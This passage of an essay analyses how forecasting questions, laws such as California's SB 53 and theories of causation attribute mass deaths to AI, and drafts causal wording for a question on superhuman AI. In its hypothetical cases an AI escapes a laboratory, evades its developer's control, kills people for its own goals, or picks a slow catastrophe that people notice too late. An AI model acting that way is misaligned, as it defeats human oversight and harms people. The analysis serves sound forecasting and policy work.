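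On its own, the test is too broad, because the collision also wouldn't have happened if the driver's parents had never met. Courts therefore also require a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the harm to be held responsible for it. To establish this in a negligence case, the injured person must show that the harm was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's negligent conduct, according to *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the Texas Law Review. A collision is a foreseeable consequence of running a red light, but not of the driver's parents meeting.

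A later event can also break the causal chain between an act and a harm. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. If lightning strikes the ambulance taking the cyclist to hospital, the driver is probably not liable for the burns. This doctrine could often apply to AI, because how a system behaves depends partly on what it encounters after release. The same article warns that a court could treat those outside influences as unforeseeable and free the developer from liability.

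Courts consider foreseeability because it would be unfair to make people pay for freak accidents. Forecasters aren't deciding who should pay, so they can count an AI catastrophe even if nobody saw it coming. A question that excluded such catastrophes would miss some of the worst possibilities.

Law and forecasting also differ over an AI that acts by itself. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm their AI models cause and would bar the defense that a model "acted on its own". Several forecasting questions, by contrast, count a catastrophe only if the AI acted on its own.

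The but-for test also has to cope with chance. Suppose a terrorist group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a pandemic virus by itself and a 1 in 20 chance with an AI's help. Out of 1,000 such groups with AI, 50 would succeed, and only one of those would have succeeded anyway (assuming that the AI never makes a group's chances worse). If an attack succeeds, the probability that it depended on the AI is

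$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.05 - 0.001}{0.05} = 98\%$$

where p₁ is the chance of success with the AI and p₀ the chance without it. Now suppose the group includes trained virologists who had a 1 in 30 chance by themselves. The same formula gives 33 percent. Each group had a 1 in 20 chance with the AI's help, but the AI probably made the difference only for the group without virologists.

### What forecasting questions count

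The 2022 tournament asked about deaths of which AI was the "direct or proximate cause". As McCaslin and colleagues restate the rule, this includes events that would not have occurred, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. "Proximate cause" therefore has a different meaning here than in court, and a lawyer who skipped the definition could misread the question. The tournament's definition doesn't require foreseeability, and it excludes remote causes through the one-year limit.

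The organizers used the same wording for nuclear weapons and added a rule of thumb that the weapons were not a proximate cause if they could have failed unexpectedly without making the event much less likely. The rule works for AI too. Suppose an army uses an AI system to schedule its fuel trucks during an invasion. If the system had crashed, officers would have drawn up the schedule on a spreadsheet, so the AI was not a proximate cause of the war.

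However, "extremely unlikely" has no numerical definition. In the example of the two terrorist groups, a probability of 2 percent surely qualifies and 67 percent surely doesn't, but forecasters could reasonably disagree about 15 percent.

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* is worded more strictly. One of its questions is whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an "artificial intelligence failure-mode". To count, the catastrophe must result principally from the deployment of AI systems. "Principally" means that AI must outweigh the other causes, some of which have their own questions in the series. "Deployment" is awkward because the draft question counts some AI that its developer never deployed, such as a system that escapes from a laboratory during testing.

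Other questions require the AI to go wrong. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and its 135 forecasters put the chance at 75 percent. The AI has to behave unexpectedly. A disaster doesn't count if the AI was following a human order to cause it, or if people caused it through negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly.

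A small play-money market, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*, goes further by excluding deaths that result from human decisions in which AI is only a tool, as in most wars. It also requires that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions, and it excludes incidents whose risks they knew about and ignored. Taken literally, that could rule out the event the market seems to be about. The heads of several leading AI companies signed a public statement in 2023 that AI poses a risk of extinction. If one of their systems later killed a million people, a trader who had bet on "never" could argue that the operators had known the risk.

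Traders still put the chance of such an event before 2100 at about 78 percent. This is one of the narrowest causal wordings in use, yet it has one of the highest forecasts, which is better evidence that a thin market is uninformative than of how the wording affects forecasts.

### An AI that nobody built

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) surveyed AI safety and governance researchers about how AI might lead to an existential catastrophe. They counted a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. The definition covers catastrophes that AI causes directly and those that would not have happened without AI's involvement. It also covers a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

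After the results came out, a reader described another case that the definition seemed to cover. Suppose nobody has built AGI by 2050, and a nuclear war that year causes an existential catastrophe. If an AGI that shared human goals would have prevented the war, humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by making different decisions about AI. The catastrophe would then count as due to AI, although no AI played any part in it. Another reader complained that the definition lumped together the dangers of too much AI and too little, which call for opposite responses.

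Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such wars. They said that in both kinds of case, humanity could have avoided the catastrophe by deciding differently about AI. They agreed that the survey's instructions should have made this clear. They guessed that most participants hadn't thought of the unbuilt AI and that the unclear instructions probably hadn't meaningfully distorted the results. However, one participant remembered being unsure whether to include such catastrophes.

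The reply is reasonable for a survey meant to find out which scenarios people think most plausible. The definition would still be bad for a forecast, because it applies the but-for test to human decisions about AI and not to anything an AI does. A sufficiently capable AI could prevent almost any disaster, so almost any disaster becomes "due to AI". Suppose someone gives a 5 percent chance to an AI killing everyone, and 1 percent each to a plague and a nuclear war that involve no AI but that AGI would have prevented. Under the definition, that person should answer 7 percent, plus a little for asteroid impacts that AGI would have prevented.

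A causal clause can include an AI that people built and that failed to do its job, without including every AI that might have existed. For example, if a health agency relies on an AI system to watch for new diseases and the system fails to report a plague, that failure contributed to the deaths.

### What laws count

California's SB 53, a law about the most capable AI models, became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It requires developers to deal with "catastrophic risk". The text reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model "will materially contribute" to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

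An AI can contribute materially to a death without being a but-for cause of it. Suppose an AI writes half the code for an attack on a hospital network, and the hackers would have finished it themselves a week later. The AI's contribution was material, but the attack would have happened anyway. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a client summary by the law firm Goodwin, loses this distinction by paraphrasing the causal phrase as "could cause".

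SB 53 narrows this broad phrase by listing what the model must do. In Goodwin's summary, it must evade its developer's control, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The law leaves out risks from information that is already public. This has much the same effect as a but-for test, because a terrorist who could have found the same instructions in a library didn't need the model.

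New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the phrase "caused or materially enabled." It counted harm that a person did with a model's help only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a foreseeable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

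The broadest official wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its 2024 definition describes an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. That suits a database of incidents, where including a doubtful case matters little, but it leaves too many doubtful cases for a forecast that has to resolve as yes or no.

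A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, tries to measure how direct the link is by counting the human actions that must follow an AI's output before the harm occurs. It treats the AI as directly responsible if the count is below a threshold. Only one further action is needed after a chatbot talks someone into suicide, while dozens might be needed after an AI designs a virus, from ordering the materials to releasing the result.

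But the threshold is proportional to the severity of the harm. If the threshold is two actions for one death, and severity means the number of deaths, then the threshold for killing 8.2 billion people is 16.4 billion actions, which excludes practically nothing. Counting actions also gives equal weight to a clerk who signs for a parcel and a scientist who spends a year perfecting the virus.

### Six cases

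The table applies six of these wordings to the same cases, treating each as the causal clause in a question about humanity's destruction. In every case, enough people die for the catastrophe to count. "Malfunction only" is the wording of the Metaculus question about AI malfunctions.

| Case | 2022 tournament | Ragnarök series | Malfunction only | Clarke and colleagues | SB 53 | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
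| An AI kills people in pursuit of its own goals | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A terrorist releases a plague that only an AI's help made possible | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI warning system raises a false alarm, and leaders launch nuclear missiles | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably no | Yes |
| Two countries fight a nuclear war over which will lead in AI | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
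| An escaped AI ruins the world's crops, and people starve over the next three years | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear war kills nearly everyone, and an AI that nobody built would have prevented it | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The malfunction wording makes it hard to judge even the case that should be easy, an AI that pursues its own goals, because somebody will nearly always have been negligent. An inquiry into such a disaster would probably find an ignored warning, an understaffed safety team or a monitoring system that someone had switched off. The case of the ruined crops has the same problem.

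The word "principally" is hard to apply to the terrorist's case. The AI was necessary, but so was the terrorist, who also wanted the deaths. The Future of Life Institute's bill would divide liability among developers according to each one's "proximate causal contribution", and a panel could try to do something similar here. If it assigned 45 percent to the AI, 35 percent to the terrorist and 20 percent to a careless laboratory, the answer would depend on whether "principally" means the largest share or more than half. A forecaster might also doubt that an AI doing exactly what its user asked counts as a "failure-mode".

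A nuclear war that began with a faulty AI's false alarm could be counted under either AI or nuclear war in the Ragnarök series, which has a separate question for nuclear war. Metaculus users put nuclear war's share of global catastrophes at 22 percent there. The tournament doesn't require a choice between the two, because both the AI and the missiles can be but-for causes. In court, the human decision to launch wouldn't necessarily break the causal chain either. Warning systems are meant to inform that decision, so a launch is a foreseeable response to a report of incoming missiles.

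Under the tournament's wording, the answer "yes" depends on whether an ordinary system would have made the same mistake. If it would have, the AI made no difference. In 1983 a Soviet warning system with no AI reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under SB 53 the answer is probably no, because raising a false alarm hardly counts as helping to release a weapon, and because the law excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which runs the American warning system.

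The war over AI would not have happened without AI, but no AI system did anything to start it. Whether the tournament counts it depends on what "involvement" means. On an ordinary reading, AI isn't involved in a war just because two sides are fighting over it. The organizers' rule of thumb favors counting the war, because a country that attacked out of fear of what its rival's new system could do might not have attacked if that system had failed the week before. The OECD's wording leaves a similar doubt, because the "development" of AI can lead to a war "indirectly".

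Whether the famine counts depends on what "the event" means in the phrase "within one year prior to the event". If the event is the ruin of the crops, the famine counts, because the AI was involved that day. If it is the moment when the population falls below the threshold, the famine doesn't count, because the AI's involvement ended three years earlier. The organizers probably intended the first reading, since their nuclear question counts deaths from nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail for years, but they didn't state this in the rule. A forecaster who correctly predicts a slow catastrophe, which an AI might choose because people would notice it too late, could therefore be scored as wrong.

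Only Clarke and colleagues' wording covers the case in which nobody built the AI. It also covers every other case in the table, so it can't separate AI from the other dangers of the century.

### From the Ragnarök forecasts to near-extinction

Metaculus has forecasts under two of these wordings, so it is possible to see whether they fit together. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asks about a fall of that size within five years, whatever the cause. The forecast is 35 percent. If such a catastrophe occurs, users put the chance that it will be due to AI at 25 percent in the latest reading, from 468 forecasters. Multiplying the two gives

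$$0.35 \times 0.25 = 0.0875$$

or about 9 percent. The near-extinction question by lbiii, with its threshold of 5,000 people, uses the tournament's causal wording and stood at 2 percent. The product is more than four times as high.

Severity can account for all of that gap. Another question in the series is whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95 percent or more. The forecast was 22 percent at one reading and 26 percent at another, which was displayed beside Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). But killing 95 percent of people would leave about 410 million alive, still far more than 5,000. On a further question, 44 forecasters gave a 22 percent chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million.

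| Step | Forecast | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, before 2100 | 35% | 35% |
| AI is the principal cause | 25% | 8.8% |
| At least 95 percent of people die | 26% | 2.3% |
| Extinction follows | 22% | 0.5% |

Adjusting for severity therefore lowers the figure too far, to 0.5 percent, a quarter of the 2 percent that users gave when asked directly. The difference in wording might explain some of the remaining gap, because the direct question is broader. It counts any catastrophe that would not have happened without AI, including the terrorist's plague and the false alarm, while the Ragnarök series counts only those for which AI is the principal cause. If wording explained the whole gap, AI would be a but-for cause of near-extinction four times as often as it was the principal cause.

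That is an upper limit, and there are other explanations for the gap. The 22 percent in the last step covers collapses from any cause, and a hostile AI could keep hunting survivors after a virus or a famine would have ended. If extinction followed an AI-caused collapse 88 percent of the time, the gap would disappear even if wording had no effect. The population can also fall below 5,000 without everyone dying.

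Forecasts can also disagree because different people answer each question. In *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), about 1,700 forecasters put extinction from any cause at 1 percent, half the probability that lbiii's 76 forecasters gave to near-extinction from AI alone. Both could be right only if about half of the near-extinctions left a few thousand people who then survived until 2100, or if AI were expected to stop just short of killing everyone. The gap is more likely due to the two questions having different forecasters.

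The inputs are also unstable. At one time users attributed 34 percent of global catastrophes to AI, 30 percent to nuclear war, 11 percent to natural pandemics, 6 percent to climate change, 3 percent to nanotechnology and 21 percent to unlisted causes. These add up to 105 percent even without engineered diseases, although a catastrophe can have only one principal cause. Earlier forecasts on the question about 95 percent mortality were about 50 percent, and using that figure would almost double the 2.3 percent in the table.

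Individual forecasters also disagree by more than any plausible change in causal wording would shift their estimates. The middle half of the forecasts for a catastrophe ran from 10 to 60 percent, and for AI's share, in an earlier Metaculus reading, from 13 to 54 percent. Someone at the low end of both ranges would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.3 percent, and someone at the high end of both would put it at 32 percent.

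A comparison with the 2022 tournament supports the same conclusion. Its superforecasters gave median probabilities of 9 percent for a global catastrophe and 2.13 percent for one caused by AI. AI's share was therefore about 24 percent, almost the same as on Metaculus, although the two groups disagreed about how dangerous the century will be. The match might be a coincidence, since the tournament's broader wording should have raised AI's share and its more skeptical forecasters should have lowered it. Measuring the effect of wording properly would require asking one group of forecasters two questions with the same threshold and date but different causal clauses, and no two of these questions form such a pair.

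### Rewriting the causal link

The but-for test is the best basis for the draft question because it depends on what would have happened without the AI, not on who deserves the blame. It should apply only to the actions of a superhuman AI system. This excludes catastrophes that such a system would have prevented if someone had built it, and wars over AI unless a system's actions helped to start them. A crude image classifier that mistakes birds for missiles no longer counts either, because it isn't superhuman. If a terrorist uses superhuman AI to start a plague but would have got the same help from a weaker model, superhuman AI didn't cause the plague.

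Without some limit, the test would still attribute too many catastrophes to AI. If a superhuman AI cured a sick child in 2040 and the child grew up to start a nuclear war in 2090, the war would not have happened without the cure. The tournament's one-year limit would exclude this case, but it might also exclude the famine. A better limit is to require that the AI's act made the catastrophe substantially more likely at the time. Curing a child doesn't noticeably raise the chance of nuclear war, since the child might just as well grow up to prevent one. But ruining the world's crops greatly raises the chance of mass death, no matter how long people take to starve.

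Doubling the chance is a reasonable minimum. By the formula for the two terrorist groups, if an AI exactly doubles the chance of an attack, there is a 50 percent probability that it made the difference. The virologists, whose chance rose by only half, would not meet this minimum. The rule can't work when the catastrophe was already more likely than not, because a chance above 50 percent can't double. That happens mostly when the catastrophe is overdetermined, meaning another cause was enough to kill everyone anyway.

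Doubling alone isn't enough. An AI might release a plague that dies out a week before an asteroid strikes, so the but-for test is still needed. A panel can't observe a world in which the AI did nothing, so it should decide on the balance of probabilities. This standard is lower than the tournament's "extremely unlikely", but a panel is more likely to apply it consistently.

The clause shouldn't require a malfunction or exclude human orders. Those conditions concern the route by which the AI causes the deaths, and they would turn a forecast about AI into one about how carefully people had behaved. After the sentences on who counts as living, the question continues:

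"Superhuman AI causes the fall if it is more likely than not that the fall would not have happened without an act by a superhuman AI system, and if that act at least doubled the chance of such a fall at the time. Acts include supplying information or designs, and failing at a task people relied on the system to perform. The existence of a system, or a race to build one, is not an act. An act counts whether or not people ordered it, and however long afterward the deaths occurred."

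## Catastrophes with several causes or no decisive event

The draft question now attributes the deaths to superhuman AI only if they would probably not have happened without something an AI system did. That test wrongly excludes deaths an AI system caused if another disaster would have killed the same people anyway. It is also hard to apply to a catastrophe that builds over decades from many small harms, because the deaths might still have happened without any one of them.

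### When either cause was enough

A catastrophe can be attributed to AI even if it has other causes. Suppose an AI system releases a plague that kills half of humanity, a nuclear war kills nearly everyone else, and the population falls below 1 million. If neither event alone would have brought the population below that threshold, both pass the but-for test.

The trouble starts when each cause was enough. Let A be 1 if an AI attack occurs and 0 if it doesn't, let N be the same for a nuclear war, and let D be 1 if the population falls below 1 million. If either disaster is enough, then

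$$D = \max(A, N)$$

If both happen on the same day, A, N and D are all 1. D would still be 1 without the attack, since max(0, 1) = 1, or without the war, since max(1, 0) = 1. This is a case of overdetermination, and because neither disaster passes the test, the test implies that nothing caused the deaths of billions of people. The AI attack also fails the draft's doubling requirement.

In a related problem, preemption, one cause acts first while a backup waits. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken without Suzy. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although nearly everyone would still say that she broke the bottle. Similarly, if an AI system's plague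 killed almost everyone in March while a nuclear arsenal sat on a timer set for April, the plague would fail the test even though nobody had died of anything else.

Two unrelated disasters of this size are very unlikely to strike on the same day. Preemption is easier to imagine, because the backup cause could be another AI. If several companies are close to building dangerous systems and one company's system kills nearly everyone, a rival's system might otherwise have done the same a few months later.

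The law professor Richard Wright, in *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001), rejects attempts to solve this by describing the deaths more exactly. Under such a description, the March deaths from plague would not have happened without the plague, whatever was coming in April. Wright objects that this begs the question, since anyone who includes "from plague" in the description has already decided what the cause was. Leaving out the plague and keeping only the date makes too many things count as causes. A doctor who kept a patient alive from February until March would then be a cause of the patient's death in March.

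### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Under Wright's own test, which goes back to *Causation in Tort Law* (Wright 1985), a condition contributed to a result if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The test develops an idea of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and most scholars consider it an improvement on their version, according to *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress 2001).

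In the model, the AI attack and the background conditions it needed, such as people's lack of immunity, are together enough for D without the war. The background conditions alone are not enough, so by this standard the attack is a cause. The same reasoning makes the war a cause. Courts have reached this result in cases where two fires merged and burned down a house.

The test also handles preemption. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, the late fire is not a cause, because a fire can burn down a house only if the house is still standing. Likewise, the missiles launched in April could not kill people who had died in March.

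A judge would have to know every condition the plague needed and whether each one held. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) objects that Wright never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright says the poison was not sufficient because Pamela had to be alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoning and the drinking already guaranteed her death, since she would die either from the poison or from something else first. And if the sufficient conditions must include her being alive, they might also have to include her having no natural immunity and nobody giving her an antidote, with no obvious place to stop.

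Wright concedes that jurors can't apply the test with full rigor, and suggests simpler questions. One is whether the conduct was a relevant part, "no matter how minimal", of a causal sequence that was actually completed. This question may suit a court, which can limit liability on other grounds. But forecasters who used it would have to attribute a catastrophe caused by a terrorist to an AI that only booked the terrorist's flight.

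### Changing or freezing the other causes

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl define causes with equations like the one for D. Their original definition, from 2001, lets a judge test one variable while changing others. If the judge sets N to 0, as if there had been no war, D is 1 with the AI attack and 0 without it, so the attack is a cause. Setting A to 0 instead shows that the war is also a cause.

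For preemption, the model needs two more variables, one for whether the plague kills people and one for whether the missiles do. The missiles kill people only if the timer is set and the plague hasn't already killed everyone. The plague still counts as a cause, because without the timer, whether people die depends on the plague alone. The same argument would make the timer a cause, except that the definition also requires that people still die when the judge returns other variables to their actual values. The missiles actually killed nobody, and if the judge keeps that fixed while removing the plague, people survive, so the timer is not a cause.

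Halpern's modified definition of 2015 is simpler and stricter. A judge may freeze other variables only at their actual values. In the case where both disasters strike together, N was actually 1, so the judge can't set it to 0, and the AI attack alone is no longer a cause. Removing both disasters prevents the deaths, so the pair is a cause and each disaster is "part of a cause". Anyone writing a forecasting question with this definition would have to specify whether being part of a cause is enough. In the preemption case, the judge holds fixed the fact that the missiles killed nobody and removes the plague. People then survive, so the plague is a cause. The timer isn't, because the plague kills everyone whether or not someone set the timer.

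The verdict can change when the model includes more detail. Suppose a panel that cares only about AI adds a variable B, which is 1 if the war happens without an AI attack, and writes D = max(A, B). Both the attack and the war happened, so B is 0. If the panel holds B at 0 and removes the attack, D becomes 0. The attack is now a full cause, and the war is not part of any cause. A panel that cared only about nuclear war could swap the roles of the attack and the war in this model and reach the opposite verdict from the same facts.

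Halpern considers this an advantage, because people then argue openly about which model best represents the world. A forecast's resolution criteria would have to include the model, but nobody writing in 2026 can list the right variables for a catastrophe in 2080.

The choice between Wright's approach and the Halpern-Pearl one may matter less. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) gives conditions under which a version of Wright's test always agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and those conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

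### A number for responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes or no with a number. Count the fewest changes, k, that would make the result depend on a given cause. The cause's degree of responsibility is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and anything that isn't a cause gets 0. When the AI attack and the war strike together, one change (removing the war) makes the deaths depend on the attack. So k is 1 and the attack's degree of responsibility is 1/2, as is the war's. With a third sufficient disaster, each would get 1/3.

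Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. If both disasters were needed to bring the population below 1 million, no change is necessary, so k is 0 and each disaster has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning voters also has a degree of 1, while in an 11–0 victory each voter has a degree of 1/6.

Under preemption, the timer gets 0. The plague gets 1 if the judge may imagine that the missiles launch on schedule and kill nobody. If that seems too far-fetched to allow, the judge has to remove the timer instead, and because that is one change, the plague gets 1/2.

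Chockler and Halpern assume that the judge knows all the relevant facts and how they are connected. A judge who doesn't can average the degrees of responsibility across the possible cases, weighting each by its probability. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the two disasters struck together, a 30 percent chance that the AI attack was the only one capable of killing so many people, and a 20 percent chance that the war had killed everyone before the attack began. The attack's expected degree of responsibility is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.55.

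A question could count any catastrophe for which this number was at least 0.5. But the formula is one of several possibilities, and Halpern calls it naive. Another formula halves the responsibility with every change, which still gives 1/2 for two sufficient causes but gives 1/4 instead of 1/3 for three.

| Test | Both strike together | AI strikes first, war is the backup | What a judge must know |
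|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause | What would have happened without each |
| Wright | Both are causes | Only the AI attack | Every condition each disaster needed, and whether it held |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | Both are causes | Only the AI attack | The right variables and equations, and which values were possible |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | Each is part of a cause | Only the AI attack | The right variables and equations, and their actual values |
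| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | AI attack 1 or 1/2, war 0 | All of the above, and which imagined changes are reasonable |

All four repairs depend on which disaster actually killed people, a fact the but-for test ignores. Survivors could probably establish that more easily than what would have happened otherwise.

### Harm that builds up

Each case so far involves a dramatic event on a particular day. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not a combination of events that is bad in total. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view. On the accumulative view, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger sets off an irreversible collapse.

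In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has left people unable to agree on basic facts, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people trust one another too little to organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

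The one-year window from the 2022 tournament doesn't suit this scenario. A panel examining the final year would find a cyberattack that was fatal only because of damage done over the previous fifteen years. If the trigger had been a solar storm, AI might not appear in the final year at all. A clause that requires AI to be the principal cause has a different problem, because the panel would have to compare AI with the wars that did most of the killing, and no single AI system would come close to outweighing them.

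The draft question asks whether "an act" at least doubled the chance of the fall, though it has no one-year window and doesn't require a principal cause. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 disruptions, each of which multiplies the chance of collapse by 1.003. No single disruption comes near to doubling that chance, but together they multiply it by about twenty, for example from 1 percent to 20 percent.

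Wright discusses a smaller case of this problem, in which 26 mill owners each discharged a little sewage into a creek and together ruined the land downstream. No owner's sewage was enough to do the damage, and probably none was necessary, but the court held that all of them had caused it. If any 15 discharges, but no fewer, were enough, each one was a necessary part of a set of 15, so all 26 pass Wright's test. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, 11 owners would have to stop before the damage depended on any one of the rest, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/12. If one company had owned all the mills, its degree of responsibility would have been 1. With AI, the degree of responsibility would likewise depend on whether a panel judges each system separately or all of them together.

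### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that may not need a trigger. It argues that current trends and incentives could cause people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, even without any single transformative advance in AI or any openly hostile AI systems.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes how humanity is expected to lose control gradually. In this account, employers replace workers with AI and let it make economic decisions, so the economy needs people less and less. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. The state becomes an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, with no real place for democratic participation. Past some point people can't reverse the process, and institutions gradually stop serving them.

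People can lose their influence without dying, so most versions of this story would not count under the draft question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version that could, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive. A panel that looked for AI's involvement in the year before the deaths might find only AI systems running farms and factories as they had for decades. If the panel looked for a principal cause, it might choose poverty, or laws that people had voted for while they still had influence.

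Paul Christiano told a similar story in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. AI systems become very good at pursuing measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, that only approximate what people want, such as less crime. As these systems make more of the world's decisions, society drifts toward the measurable goals and people lose the ability to correct its course. Christiano called this going out with a whimper. In the essay's more violent ending, some AI systems have learned to seek influence for its own sake. People have come to depend on them, and many of these systems fail at once during a crisis such as a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. The crisis would be the obvious cause to blame, but people might have recovered from it if the systems had kept working.

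### Whether anyone can forecast such stories

Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios are too loosely specified and too unlikely to serve as forecasts. In the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, each change reinforces the next, and hardly anything counteracts them. But people notice what is happening to them and organize. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, because their institutions differ.

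To bring the world's population below 1 million, as the draft question requires, a gradual decline would have to reach practically every country. One medium-sized country where people stayed in charge and had enough to eat would make the answer no.

The argument from resistance is less convincing. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance could also make things worse, and Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI might itself set off major social conflict.

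Jedlička is surely right that events are unlikely to follow either account exactly, but this is true of every detailed story about the future, including stories about a sudden takeover. A forecaster needs the total probability of all the routes to the outcome. If ten gradual routes each had a 0.3 percent chance and no two could happen together, their total would be 3 percent.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many small disruptions. She answers that the complexity makes the account more realistic, and that researchers could monitor warning signs and run simulations. Her answer is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't yet help forecasters, because she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Without them, two people can disagree about whether the same decline in public trust is ordinary or a step toward collapse.

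### AI as a risk factor

AI can also make a different disaster more likely without causing it. Ord separates existential risks, such as an engineered pandemic, from existential risk factors, which raise the probability of an existential catastrophe from another source. War between great powers is a typical risk factor. It would probably not kill everyone, but it could lead countries to build and use weapons that might.

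In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25 percent that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The respondents were self-selected, and the question didn't specify a cause. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war after civilization had collapsed. If AI had caused the collapse, the war's victims would count as deaths from AI under the but-for test, but probably as deaths from nuclear weapons under a principal-cause clause.

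An all-or-nothing rule handles risk factors crudely. Suppose the chance of a plague that kills nearly everyone would be 2 percent without AI, and AI raises it to 3 percent by spreading knowledge of biology. If the plague happens, the chance that AI made the difference is only one in three, so the answer to the draft question is no. The forecast therefore leaves out the percentage point of risk that AI added. If AI instead raises the chance to 5 percent, it probably made the difference when the plague happens, so the forecast includes all 5 points, although 2 of them would exist without AI. Measuring the AI's contribution properly requires comparing the risk in worlds with and without it.

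### Rewriting the rule for shared causes

The draft question needs one rule for acts that add up and another for rival causes that would each have been enough alone. For acts that add up, a panel should be able to judge the acts of many superhuman AI systems together, but it should include only acts that each made the fall more likely. Otherwise, in a world where AI runs most of the economy, the panel would be asking what would have happened without that economy, which almost any war would depend on. Acts by ordinary AI systems still don't count, which excludes much of what Kasirzadeh describes.

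When another cause would also have been enough to produce the catastrophe, the panel can set that cause aside, as the original Halpern-Pearl definition allows, and then apply the usual tests. This attributes the catastrophe to the AI if its attack strikes together with a nuclear war, or if its plague kills people before the missiles launch or a rival's AI acts. But it would also count an AI attack that was only a backup to the other cause. To exclude that case, the panel should require that the AI's acts contributed to at least a tenth of the deaths, a toll that would be a global catastrophe by itself.

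Under this rule a single catastrophe could count as a yes for both AI and nuclear war, so nobody should add the forecasts for different causes together. After the sentence about when the deaths occurred, the question continues:

"The panel counts acts by superhuman AI systems that each made the fall more likely as one act. If those acts were enough to cause the fall on their own and contributed to at least a tenth of the deaths, the panel ignores any other cause that was also enough when applying these tests."

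## Specifying the route from the AI system to human deaths

The draft question now has rules for deciding whether an AI system caused the deaths, but it doesn't specify how the system would cause them. One forecaster might reach 5 percent by studying engineered diseases, while another might reach the same figure with no weapon in mind, because they think an AI able to outperform whole fields of experts would find a way. Skeptics often ask for the causal route, meaning the sequence of events that would lead from an AI system to mass death, and take a vague answer as a sign that the danger is imaginary. The people most worried about AI reply that nobody should expect to know the route in advance.

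### Looking for a route that works

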